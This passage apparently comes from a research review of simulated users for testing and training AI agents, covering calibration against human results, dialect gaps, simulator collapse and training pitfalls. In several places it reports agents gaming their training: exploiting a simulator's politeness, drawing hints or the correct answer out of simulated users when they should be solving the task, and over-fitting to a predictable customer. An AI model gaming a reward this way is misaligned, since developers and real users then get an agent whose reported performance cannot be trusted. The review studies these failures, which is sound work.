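| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The differences average 8.6 points, so people who behaved exactly like the simulator would still appear to differ from it by at least that much, more than half of the reported 15.1. The effect would be smaller if, on most tasks, the agent either nearly always passed or nearly always failed, because five runs would then sort those tasks well.

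The calculation does not fully explain the results with people. It predicts success rates of 14 per cent for the hardest tasks and 57 per cent for those with three passes, but the rates with people were 30.8 and 39.0 per cent. Simulators may really underestimate success on some hard tasks, for example if the model misreads a complicated instruction in the same way every time. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change the average substantially.

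Rerunning the unchanged simulator on the 18 tasks would show how much of the result is due to sorting the tasks into levels, but the study's later runs all changed the prompt too. When the researchers asked the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which suggests that the levels were unstable.

Zhou and colleagues' sorting is much less vulnerable because they set each task's difficulty by its average over all the simulators. Their main evidence of inflation is a comparison of overall pass rates, which needs no sorting. The overall pass rates in *Lost in Simulation* also suggest inflation, at 50.0 per cent in simulation and 45.2 per cent with US participants. This support is weak because the pass rate with the less polite simulator was 46.7 per cent.

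### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* recruited about 40 people for most of its groups, including speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in three age bands. It also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Participants | Pass rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
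| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as changing an order to the wrong item. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. Differences between the countries were not statistically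 significant.

The calibration errors show that one simulated customer cannot represent all these groups, but they don't measure how well it imitates each group's way of speaking. The simulated pass rates are the same for every group, so a group with unusually low success will tend to have a larger error whatever the reason.

Giving the simulator a typical first name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of this effect is probably noise, because the researchers sorted the tasks again after each change.

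### Tutoring, writing and shopping

Simulators look better when used to compare assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. They had GPT-4o play the user and separately rate the assistant. They averaged the ratings within 27 groups, each covering one assistant at one difficulty level or on one type of document, and compared the averages with people's ratings.

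For maths tutoring, the rank correlation with people was 0.61. It rose to 0.77 when the prompt described how the individual user interacted, such as their message length and whether they asked for clarification. For documents, a profile that also covered preferences and writing style raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with five to seven dollars for one with a person.

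These are good results, especially since GPT-4o's ratings of the original human conversations reached only 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the human user in tutoring lowered the figure by just 0.06. However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings, and reported the best of several types of profile. The nine assistants also included some weak ones, which are easy to rank. In a later test of 18 assistants, the simulator clearly identified a poor writing assistant but barely separated the good ones. Phi-3 Medium received an average rating of 5.57 out of 10 for its interaction with simulated writers, while the other 17 received between 8.82 and 9.10.

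Meshi and colleagues tested whether a simulator can react sensibly to an assistant unlike any in its training data. They randomly assigned shoppers either a helpful assistant or one that misread their requests and wandered off the subject. They then built three simulators: one that used only a prompt, one that looked up similar human conversations before each message, and one fine-tuned on the human conversations. For this test, the last two used only conversations with the helpful assistant. With the unhelpful assistant, both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

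Even so, a classifier trained on both kinds of conversation could tell simulated users from people with 99 per cent accuracy. A simpler one that looked only at single words and word pairs was 92 per cent accurate. These differences may not matter to an agent, which may respond the same way to "yes" and "Yes, please". The reactions to the bad assistant are more relevant, although the test covered only one kind of bad service.

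A simulator can also mislead a developer about which features of an agent matter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated interactions with an experiment involving 290 people. The scenarios were hiring negotiations and transactions in which the AI might withhold information. In simulation, the user's personality and the AI's design had comparable effects on the outcome. With people, the AI's design mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. This may be because a model told to be agreeable is agreeable in every message, while personality affects people's behaviour less consistently. A developer who relied on the simulations might put too much effort into adapting the agent to different personalities and too little into deciding what reasoning to show.

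### Simulators fitted to another agent's logs

Companies often have logs of real customers talking to their current agent. Training a simulator on these logs can improve its style but can also build that agent's faults into the simulated customer. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method in which developers label each complete conversation, for example as "frustrated customer" or "made a purchase", and then train the simulator to write the customer's messages given the label.

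Suppose the old agent recommended products A and B equally often. Customers bought A 80 per cent of the time it was recommended and B 20 per cent of the time, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. If a new agent always recommends A, real customers would buy 80 per cent of the time. But if the simulator receives the outcome labels in their old proportions, simulated customers will still buy only 50 per cent of the time and the test will show no improvement, because each label fixes the outcome before the agent says anything.

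The same thing can happen less visibly with labels that sound like character traits. A customer may look "easily frustrated" in the logs because the old agent kept giving useless answers. A simulator given that label may complain even to a new agent that answers well. Dou and colleagues' profiles carry a similar risk, since they include how well a student understood the maths in a conversation with one tutor.

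Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message and expressed negative feelings in 11.9 per cent of cases. The simulator that used labels from whole conversations wrote 25.4 words per message and expressed negative feelings in 26.8 per cent of cases. Errors also built up as conversations went on. Across the four new assistants, the variance in simulated customers' total word count was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six turns or more.

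One proposed remedy is to limit labels to what was settled before the conversation, such as the customer's goal. Another is to have the simulator estimate the customer's mood at each turn from the conversation so far, then write the next message. A third is to also give the simulator the new agent's instructions. Estimating the mood at each turn kept the variance in the longest conversations to 1.4 times the human figure, and adding the agent's instructions reduced it to 1.1 times. However, developers have less control over the simulated customer. They can ask for one with little patience but can no longer guarantee one who ends up angry, because that depends on the agent.

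This fits with Meshi and colleagues' more encouraging result. Their fine-tuned simulator learned from the conversation up to each message, without a label revealing the outcome. But like the Hanabi clones, such a simulator can still go wrong in situations its training data did not contain.

### Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

A biased simulator can still be useful if the developer measures the bias. Suppose an agent passes 80 per cent of 1,000 tasks with a simulated customer. The developer then draws another 100 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with the simulator. The agent passes 62 per cent with people and 78 per cent with the simulator. On these paired tasks, the simulator is 16 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

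80 + (62 − 78) = 64 per cent

The same sum can be written as 62 + (80 − 78). The human results provide most of the estimate, and the simulated runs add two points because the paired tasks were slightly harder than the rest.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the person and the simulator get different results on the same task. A gap of 16 points means their results differ on at least 16 of the 100 tasks.

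| Method | Paired tasks with different results | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 16 | ±7.6 points |
| Corrected estimate | 24 | ±9.4 points |
| Corrected estimate | 44, about as many as if the results were unrelated | ±12.9 points |
| The 100 human results alone | – | ±9.5 points |

The correction removes the simulator's average bias in every row, but it narrows the margin only if the two results match on at least about three quarters of the tasks. That may be hard to achieve. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring data, when two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one of them reached the right answer in 35 per cent of 34 pairs. Running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the results would remove some of the noise at little cost. The developer can also give the simulated adjustment less weight. Half weight would give 62 + 0.5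 × (80 − 78) = 63 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the paired tasks are a random sample from the pool. Zhou and colleagues recommend a human test set that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the developer deliberately picks a higher proportion of hard tasks than the pool contains, they have to work out the correction separately for each difficulty level and weight it by that level's share of the pool. The margins also assume that a different person does each task. If ten people do ten tasks each, the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

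The simulator, the agent and the scoring must stay the same throughout, which may require checking that the provider has not changed the model behind the simulator. Adding simulated data cannot correct for unrepresentative participants. If the 100 participants are all young speakers of Standard American English, the estimate of 64 per cent applies to customers like them.

The 16-point correction also applies only to the agent the developer tested. A new version may handle impatient people better, or it may have learned to depend on the simulator's politeness, especially if it trained with that simulator. Either would change the gap, so finding out whether the new version is better for people requires testing both versions with people.

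## What agents learn from simulated users

A developer who corrects a simulated pass rate with human data is measuring an agent that already exists. Training creates a new agent and selects it by its score in simulation. For any policy π, that score is

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. The policy with the highest simulated score tends to be good with real users, but it also tends to be one whose score the simulator inflates. This happens even if the errors average zero over all the policies that training could have chosen.

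Suppose there are 100 candidate policies whose real pass rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. The simulator's errors are independent of the pass rates, average zero and have the same standard deviation. On average, the policy that wins in simulation scores 77.7 per cent there and 68.9 per cent with real users. It is about nine points better than the average candidate, but the simulator overstates its pass rate by about nine points. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points instead, the winner scores 88.0 per cent in simulation and 65.6 per cent with real users, so a less accurate simulator produces a higher simulated score but a worse agent. Reinforcement learning can also find errors that a random set of candidates would rarely exploit, because it keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever raised the score.

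Many of these errors come from simulating the wrong mixture of users. For example, a sales agent might have two pitches. Pitch A succeeds with 80 per cent of type-1 users and 10 per cent of type-2 users, while pitch B succeeds with 60 per cent of both. If 95 per cent of simulated users are type 1, pitch A succeeds with 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 = 76.5 per cent of them, so the agent learns pitch A. If real users are split evenly between the two types, pitch A succeeds with 45 per cent of them, while pitch B would have succeeded with 60 per cent. The agent learns the wrong pitch for these real users whenever more than about 71 per cent of simulated users are type 1.

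An agent that could tell the types apart during the conversation would use A with type 1 and B with type 2, and succeed with 70 per cent of real users. However, the agent has little incentive to learn this in simulation, because type-2 users are rare there. Telling the types apart raises its success rate over pitch A by only 2.5 points in simulation, compared with 25 points with real users.

A simulator can also pass the usual accuracy checks and still be useless for training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural-network simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings of a walking robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the networks had no examples of what leads to one. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. Similarly, an agent could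 not learn what makes customers give up from a simulator fitted to logs that contain only patient customers.

### How small errors mislead training over a conversation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on the gap for a policy that talks to a simulated user for H turns:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i)·δ_i, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1

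R_max is the largest possible reward in one turn, and δ_i is the average difference between the reply probabilities of the real and the simulated user at turn i. In a ten-turn conversation, a mismatch at the first turn counts ten times as much as the same mismatch at the last turn, because it can change every turn that follows. As with the simpler limit for a slightly inaccurate partner, the possible damage grows with the square of the conversation's length.

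δ_i is averaged over the conversations that π has with real users, so the simulator does not need to be accurate in every possible situation. However, δ_i changes whenever the policy does. A simulator that is accurate for the agent a company uses today may be inaccurate for that agent after a thousand more training steps.

Wang and colleagues found that prompted simulators often accepted wrong answers. In their example, an agent proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would reject it and ask for a revision, but the simulated user praises it, and the agent learns that careless edits are fine. The simulated users were also given the correct answer in their instructions and sometimes revealed it too early. An agent can then earn its reward by drawing the answer out of the user instead of solving the problem.

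Training on recorded conversations avoids these faults, but the recordings contain what people said to a different agent, so the new agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the simulator on human messages, then freeze it and train the agent in live conversations with it. They report that live training worked better than training on recordings and that fine-tuning the simulator improved results further.

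### Simulator collapse

Most developers use a single language model to play every user. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue that this systematically produces agents that generalise badly, and they call the cause simulator collapse. The model playing the user is mode-collapsed, meaning it gives its most typical kind of reply far more often than a varied group of people would. The agent over-fits to narrow strategies that exploit these replies, then does poorly with other simulators and with real users.

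The loss of variety seems to come with the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained this way keep using the same assistant-like language even when the prompt describes a persona. It recommends building simulators from models without this training.

Yu and colleagues also give a formal account of the collapse. The two pitches illustrate its effect. Suppose 60 per cent of real users are type 1, so B is the better pitch. A collapsed simulator exaggerates the majority's share. We can imitate this by raising both shares to a power greater than one and rescaling them to add up to one.

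| Power | Simulated users of type 1 | Pitch A in simulation | Pitch B in simulation | Pitch learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no collapse) | 60% | 52% | 60% | B |
| 2 | 69% | 58% | 60% | B |
| 3 | 77% | 64% | 60% | A |
| 10 | 98% | 79% | 60% | A |

In every row, the simulator correctly represents which type is more common. But once the exaggeration is strong enough, the agent learns the wrong pitch, and its training score rises as the simulator becomes less accurate.

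Developers can cause a similar exaggeration through the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, to the power 1/T, so at 0.1 the model nearly always picks the most probable one. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with simulated customers at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Training reward rose faster and ended higher with the low-temperature customer. But on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with an added telecoms domain, that agent's performance deteriorated, while the performance of the agent trained at 1.0 did not.

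Over-fitting to a simulator would produce this pattern. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn phrasings that get a predictable customer to give extra hints. Their main training method bases the reward on a comparison of the final database with the correct one, so getting more information out of the customer would help, but flattering a judge would not. However, the comparison between temperatures appears to rest on one agent for each, and two training runs can differ by chance.

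The test customers were language models too, and in the paper's main results DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The paper's best agent passed 79.5 per cent of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7 per cent before training. The paper compares this with 80.0 per cent for GPT-5, which was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the customer moved one agent's pass rate by up to nine points, so we can't tell from the half-point difference which agent would serve people better.

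A temperature of 1.0 only restores the model's own range of replies, which may already be too narrow. Yu and colleagues test two ways to widen it. In Verbalized Sampling, which does not train the simulator, the simulator writes out a distribution of possible replies and the program draws one. In co-training, the agent learns with a population of simulators that are also being trained, so it cannot rely on any single simulator's habits.

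Verbalized Sampling and co-training were tested on three multi-turn benchmarks: τ²-bench, CooperBench, and Persuasion for Good, in which the agent asks for charitable donations. Compared with training against one simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success in held-out tests by up to 9 per cent, and co-training raised the gain to as much as 14 per cent. A study with real users showed a similar gain. The trained agents also kept a wider range of strategies. These figures are best cases, and typical gains may be smaller.

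More variety doesn't always help, as the partner populations in Overcooked showed. If 95 per cent of real customers were type 1, an agent trained on a simulator that split them evenly would learn pitch B and lose 16.5 points. Simulators that keep learning through co-training can also drift away from human behaviour and, like self-play partners, settle into private conventions with the agent.

### A controlled test with 283 people

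The best evidence on which simulators to train with comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and varied only the simulated user. In each conversation, the assistant had up to five turns to work out what the user wanted. Two language models that were given the user's goal then scored the conversation from 0 to 10.

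All the simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest only role-played a user. Another opened with a real person's first message and role-played the rest. A third role-played a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who wants quick answers. A fourth was fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

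Suh and colleagues compared the assistants in several ways:

- On WildBench, each assistant wrote the next reply in 1,024 real conversations, and other language models checked it against a list of requirements. The assistant that met more of them won.
- In the cross-simulator test, each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with other assistants.
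- In the human study, 283 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each of at least five turns.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Score out of 100 with held-out fine-tuned simulator | Wins against untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1 | – |
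| Role-playing | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 59.9% | 74.7 | Not tested |
| Role-playing, personas | 61.3% | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

People showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from 46.5 to 54.9 per cent, so the training may have helped or harmed slightly. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won about seven comparisons for every five it lost, and beat the role-play-trained assistant 57.3 per cent of the time. Participants often described its writing as more personal and natural, and found the role-play-trained assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

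Personas and real opening messages improved the WildBench results but did not close the gap. Replacing the persona simulator's model with the newer, more capable Qwen3-32B changed the win rate from 61.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error. This fits the earlier finding that more capable models are not reliably better at playing customers. Win rates did rise with the size of the fine-tuned simulator, from 67.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 68.4 at 14 billion and 75.0 at 32 billion. A larger model imitates human messages more accurately when fine-tuned on them, but with only a prompt it writes like a more fluent assistant.

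The benefit also depended on the task. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of requirements met, and was not significant in maths or coding. The correct answer to a maths question depends little on the user's manner. The human study's 58.1 per cent comes only from writing tasks, where a realistic user seems to matter most.

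The result has several other limits. A 3-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and Suh and colleagues repeated the training only with a smaller one, of 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger assistant may already handle short, vague messages well and gain less from practising with them. They describe training one assistant for each simulator, and the reported margins of error do not account for variation between training runs. In the human study, each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so an assistant that gave a poor reply did not have to deal with a confused or annoyed user afterwards. The difference might have been larger if each assistant had held separate conversations.

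The cross-simulator tests support that last point. With the fine-tuned simulator as the partner, the lead over an assistant trained with a role-player and real opening messages grew as conversations went on, but with the role-player it stayed small because the role-player's tidy follow-up messages never became harder to answer. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have seen almost no reason to prefer either assistant.

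### Does practice with difficult users help?

People give shorter and less complete answers than simulators, so an obvious remedy is to make the simulated user less helpful. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding parts of what a cooperative simulated customer said. Before each reply reached the agent, each sentence had a fixed probability of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated customer saw its own full reply and was not told what the agent had missed. This method kept the customer's goals and knowledge the same, whereas prompting the customer to be vaguer might have changed them.

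They trained two small agents, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. These are the pass rates of the larger agent:

| Replies during training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
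| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking sentences in replies hurt every agent, and training with masked replies did not reliably help. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with full replies did best even when 40 per cent of sentences were missing. On ToolWOZ, training with 20 per cent masking raised the score by 2.5 points in the hardest test, but three runs of a single set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing the masking levels or raising them gradually produced no gain larger than that variation.

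When the prompt included a warning that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked questions five times as often after a masked reply, but its success on ToolWOZ changed by no more than two points. The agent was poor at noticing what information it lacked, and it wrongly flagged as missing about half of the details it had received.

The training method is a likely explanation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of these studies use, runs several conversations on the same task and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every conversation fails because the booking date was never conveyed, all the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing. If one succeeds because the date happened to be conveyed, GRPO gives every message in that conversation the same credit, including the useless ones.

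Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried before each action. It then compares messages from different conversations that reached the same written state. The smaller agent passed 76.8 per cent of ToolWOZ tasks with STAGPO and 72.0 per cent with GRPO, with 40 per cent masking in both training and testing. This 4.8-point lead is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between identical runs, although STAGPO also came first at the two milder settings. STAGPO began with a short round of supervised training that GRPO did not have, but that alone cannot explain the gain, since another method with the same start reached only 57.9 per cent.

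In an exploratory study with single runs, they also varied the size of the model playing the customer. After four passes through the training data, the agents trained with the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions each did better with their own customer. After eight passes, each did better with the other's customer. A developer who stopped at either point could have been confidently wrong about which simulator was better.

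Missing sentences are only one kind of difficulty, and they resemble a bad phone line more than a customer who is embarrassed or doesn't know which details matter. A person also notices when the agent seems to have missed something and may repeat it unprompted. The result shows that making a simulated user more difficult does not automatically make it a better training partner, but it provides little evidence about training with users who are difficult in more human ways.

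### MIMESIS

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to build those more human difficulties into a simulator. They trained open models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages. The models first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. They were then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, which taught the models to write a private thought before each public message.

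In the last stage, reinforcement learning taught the simulator when and how to show 13 awkward behaviours found in the same conversations. Examples include judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements halfway through, and ignoring a request for clarification. A third of the customer-service exercises in this stage asked for no such behaviour. A language model scored each exercise for whether the behaviour appeared (e), its timing (p), its naturalness (n) and its consistency with the facts (c):

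reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward was halved if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it was impatient.

Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS, the 9-billion-parameter simulator, and trained one agent with it and another in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents across eight task environments, three of them absent from training, with nine language models that neither had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, it led by 4.3 points.

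An extra training signal raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages and writes notes on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent then rereads its original reply alongside the notes, and training reinforces the words that the notes make more probable. The deployed agent receives neither the notes nor the thoughts.

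The consistency across nine test users is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much the agents learned from either simulator. The private thoughts are a model's guesses about what users think, so they may also add simulator errors that agents learn to exploit. All nine test users were language models, and Phan and colleagues claim only that their agents transfer to other simulators, so it remains open whether the gains carry over to people.

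Phan and colleagues' human baseline also needs care, because it looks as if they reused Zhou and colleagues' human results with a newer agent. They state that a GPT-5.5 agent passed 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real users and 82.4 to 84.4 per cent with three leading commercial models as customers. Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6 per cent with people, but their agent was GPT-5.2. Both papers also put the calibration error between groups of people at about 8 points.

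If so, part of the apparent inflation of about 20 points comes from the better agent, which would probably pass more tasks with people too. The same problem affects the claim that MIMESIS is unusually well calibrated, with an error of 6.9 points. A simulator that is harder to serve than real people would look accurate if its extra difficulty offset the agent's improvement. Separating the simulator's error from the agent's improvement would require a new human test with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

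### Keeping the simulator accurate during training

Except in co-training, every simulator in these studies stayed fixed while the agent learned. Suh and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes. Their simulator had learned from conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024. Tennenholtz and colleagues showed a fine-tuned simulator each new agent's instructions, which reduced its errors with unfamiliar agents. This would help less during reinforcement learning, where the agent's behaviour can change while its instructions stay the same.

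One precaution is to start each simulated conversation from the middle of a real one and run it for only a few turns. If the mismatch δ is the same at every turn, Wang and colleagues' limit falls from 55δ for ten turns to 3δ for two. Much of this drop comes from counting fewer turns, but the average per turn also falls, from 5.5δ to 1.5δ. But the agent gets no practice with the later consequences of what it says, and the real openings still come from conversations with a different agent.

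Developers can also collect new human conversations with the current agent and retrain the simulator on them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose where new data would help most. A second model, the critic, searches for situations where the simulator's errors matter, and the simulator then trains on those. In a navigation task, the simulator first trained on data from random movement. The critic found that it was wrong about a strong wind in a narrow passage on the way to the goal, and further training there corrected the error.

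The navigation program could generate new data wherever the critic indicated. Placing people in the middle of an arbitrary conversation is harder, but a company could recruit participants for the situations its agent now creates most often. It could also compare how the agent performs with people and with the simulator at several points during training. If the simulated score keeps rising while the human score stalls, further training is probably teaching the agent about the simulator.

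Using a language model's approval as the measure of realism can make simulated users less realistic. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* cites work in which simulators trained to satisfy a judge became less likely to produce what people had written. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) removes the outside judge and lets the simulated user rate each reply. Assistants with 1.5 billion parameters improved more on WildBench when trained with these ratings than with an external judge, and training took much less computation. But the same model supplies both the conversation and the reward, so an error in how it simulates users can distort both.

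### How well held-out simulators predict results with people

Testing with unfamiliar simulators takes little effort, and the study by Suh and colleagues allows a direct comparison with people's preferences. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator ranked first with the held-out simulator, on WildBench and among participants. Results differed for the one trained with basic role-play. It scored 12 points more than the untrained assistant with the held-out simulator, but people preferred it only 50.6 per cent of the time.

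The two language models that scored the held-out conversations had also supplied the training reward. The assistant may therefore have over-fitted to those judges, which would raise its score with any simulated user. WildBench used different judges, and its results were closer to those of the human study, though they still overstated the benefits. The two trained assistants scored 5.4 and 18.4 points above an even split against the untrained one on WildBench, compared with 0.6 and 8.1 points in the human study. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since the human study covered only writing.

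This is weak evidence for any general rule, because only three assistants were tested on people. Yu and colleagues report a second case in which gains with held-out simulators accompanied a similar gain with real users. In Overcooked, results with human proxies predicted performance with people better than cross-play between artificial agents did.

A poor result with held-out simulators is more informative than a good one. If an agent does well with its training partner but badly with several others, it has probably learned that partner's habits, and there is little point in testing it on people until this is fixed. An agent that does well with all of them may still depend on something the simulators share, such as patience, full sentences or a willingness to answer every question. Nine simulators that all behave like assistants can amount to far fewer than nine independent tests. A held-out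 set should therefore include simulators fitted to human messages from different sources, with judges not used in training. Even then, a lead of a few points justifies a human comparison but does not settle which agent people would prefer.

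## Commercial language models as partners

A policy's partner at deployment may be a hosted language model, which a provider runs and other firms use through an API. For example, a sales agent may negotiate with a customer's buying agent, or two companies' coding agents may work on the same program.

Preparing for a language-model partner is easier than preparing for people in one respect, because a developer who knows which model the other firm uses can call it during training instead of simulating it. At the ten cents per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid for simulated users, 100,000 training conversations would cost about $10,000. But the partner's behavior also depends on the instructions, spending limit and tools that the other firm gives the model, and that firm has little reason to reveal any of these to a seller.

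Even if a developer got all these details right, performance could fall later. The other firm may switch models, or the provider may change the model it serves under the same name. The same model can also answer identical requests differently, and some requests fail or get a response too late to be useful.

### Different models make different partners

Investment decisions give a simple measure of how much hosted models differ. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent models from several providers the same startup pitch, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each model responded 5,400 times per test, stating whether it would invest and how much. Facchini was studying bias, but the results also show how often each model would agree to invest when an agent pitched to it.

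| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Invested | Model in September 2026 | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2024 version | 100% | Mistral Large, 2025 version | 100% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59% | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 74% |
| Anthropic | – | – | Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% |

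A policy that practised this pitch with GPT-4.1 would succeed every time, so it would not learn how to persuade a partner after an initial refusal. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the same pitch would fail two times in five.

Much smaller differences can make a policy fail when training pushes it to the limit of what its partner accepts. Suppose a product costs the seller 60 euros and the training partner accepts any price up to 100. The policy learns to ask for 100 and earns 40. If the buyer's firm switches to a model that accepts at most 95, the policy earns nothing, although a price of 90 would have earned 30 from either model. Training with varied buyers would teach the policy to leave a margin. If their limits were spread evenly between 80 and 110, the best fixed price would be 85.

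Which model takes which role can also matter in cooperative tasks. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes that two agents solve together. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) includes instructions for such a game. Each agent gets a map of the same maze with some squares hidden, and the two maps together contain enough information to solve it. The agents have to agree on each move and then make it together.

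Models that solved mazes well on their own did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves. The drop was especially severe in distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which model started the conversation. When a stronger model handled the first steps for a weaker one, the weaker model's results improved substantially. A test of two different models therefore needs to include runs with each model starting, since a single score could come from a favourable order. Mixing models is not always harmful. In Hanabi, mixed teams of language models scored between what the two models scored when each played with copies of itself.

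### Coding agents that share a program

Agents paired with a different model may do poorly for reasons other than the difference between the models. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but each saw only its own feature's description. The researchers then merged the changes automatically and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

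| Model | One agent builds both features | Two copies build one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's other figures for this loss include 30 per cent in the abstract and 41 per cent after adjusting for task difficulty. A mismatch between models can't explain the loss, because each pair consisted of two copies of one model. A developer should check how each model does with its own copy before blaming a mixed pair's failures on a mismatch.

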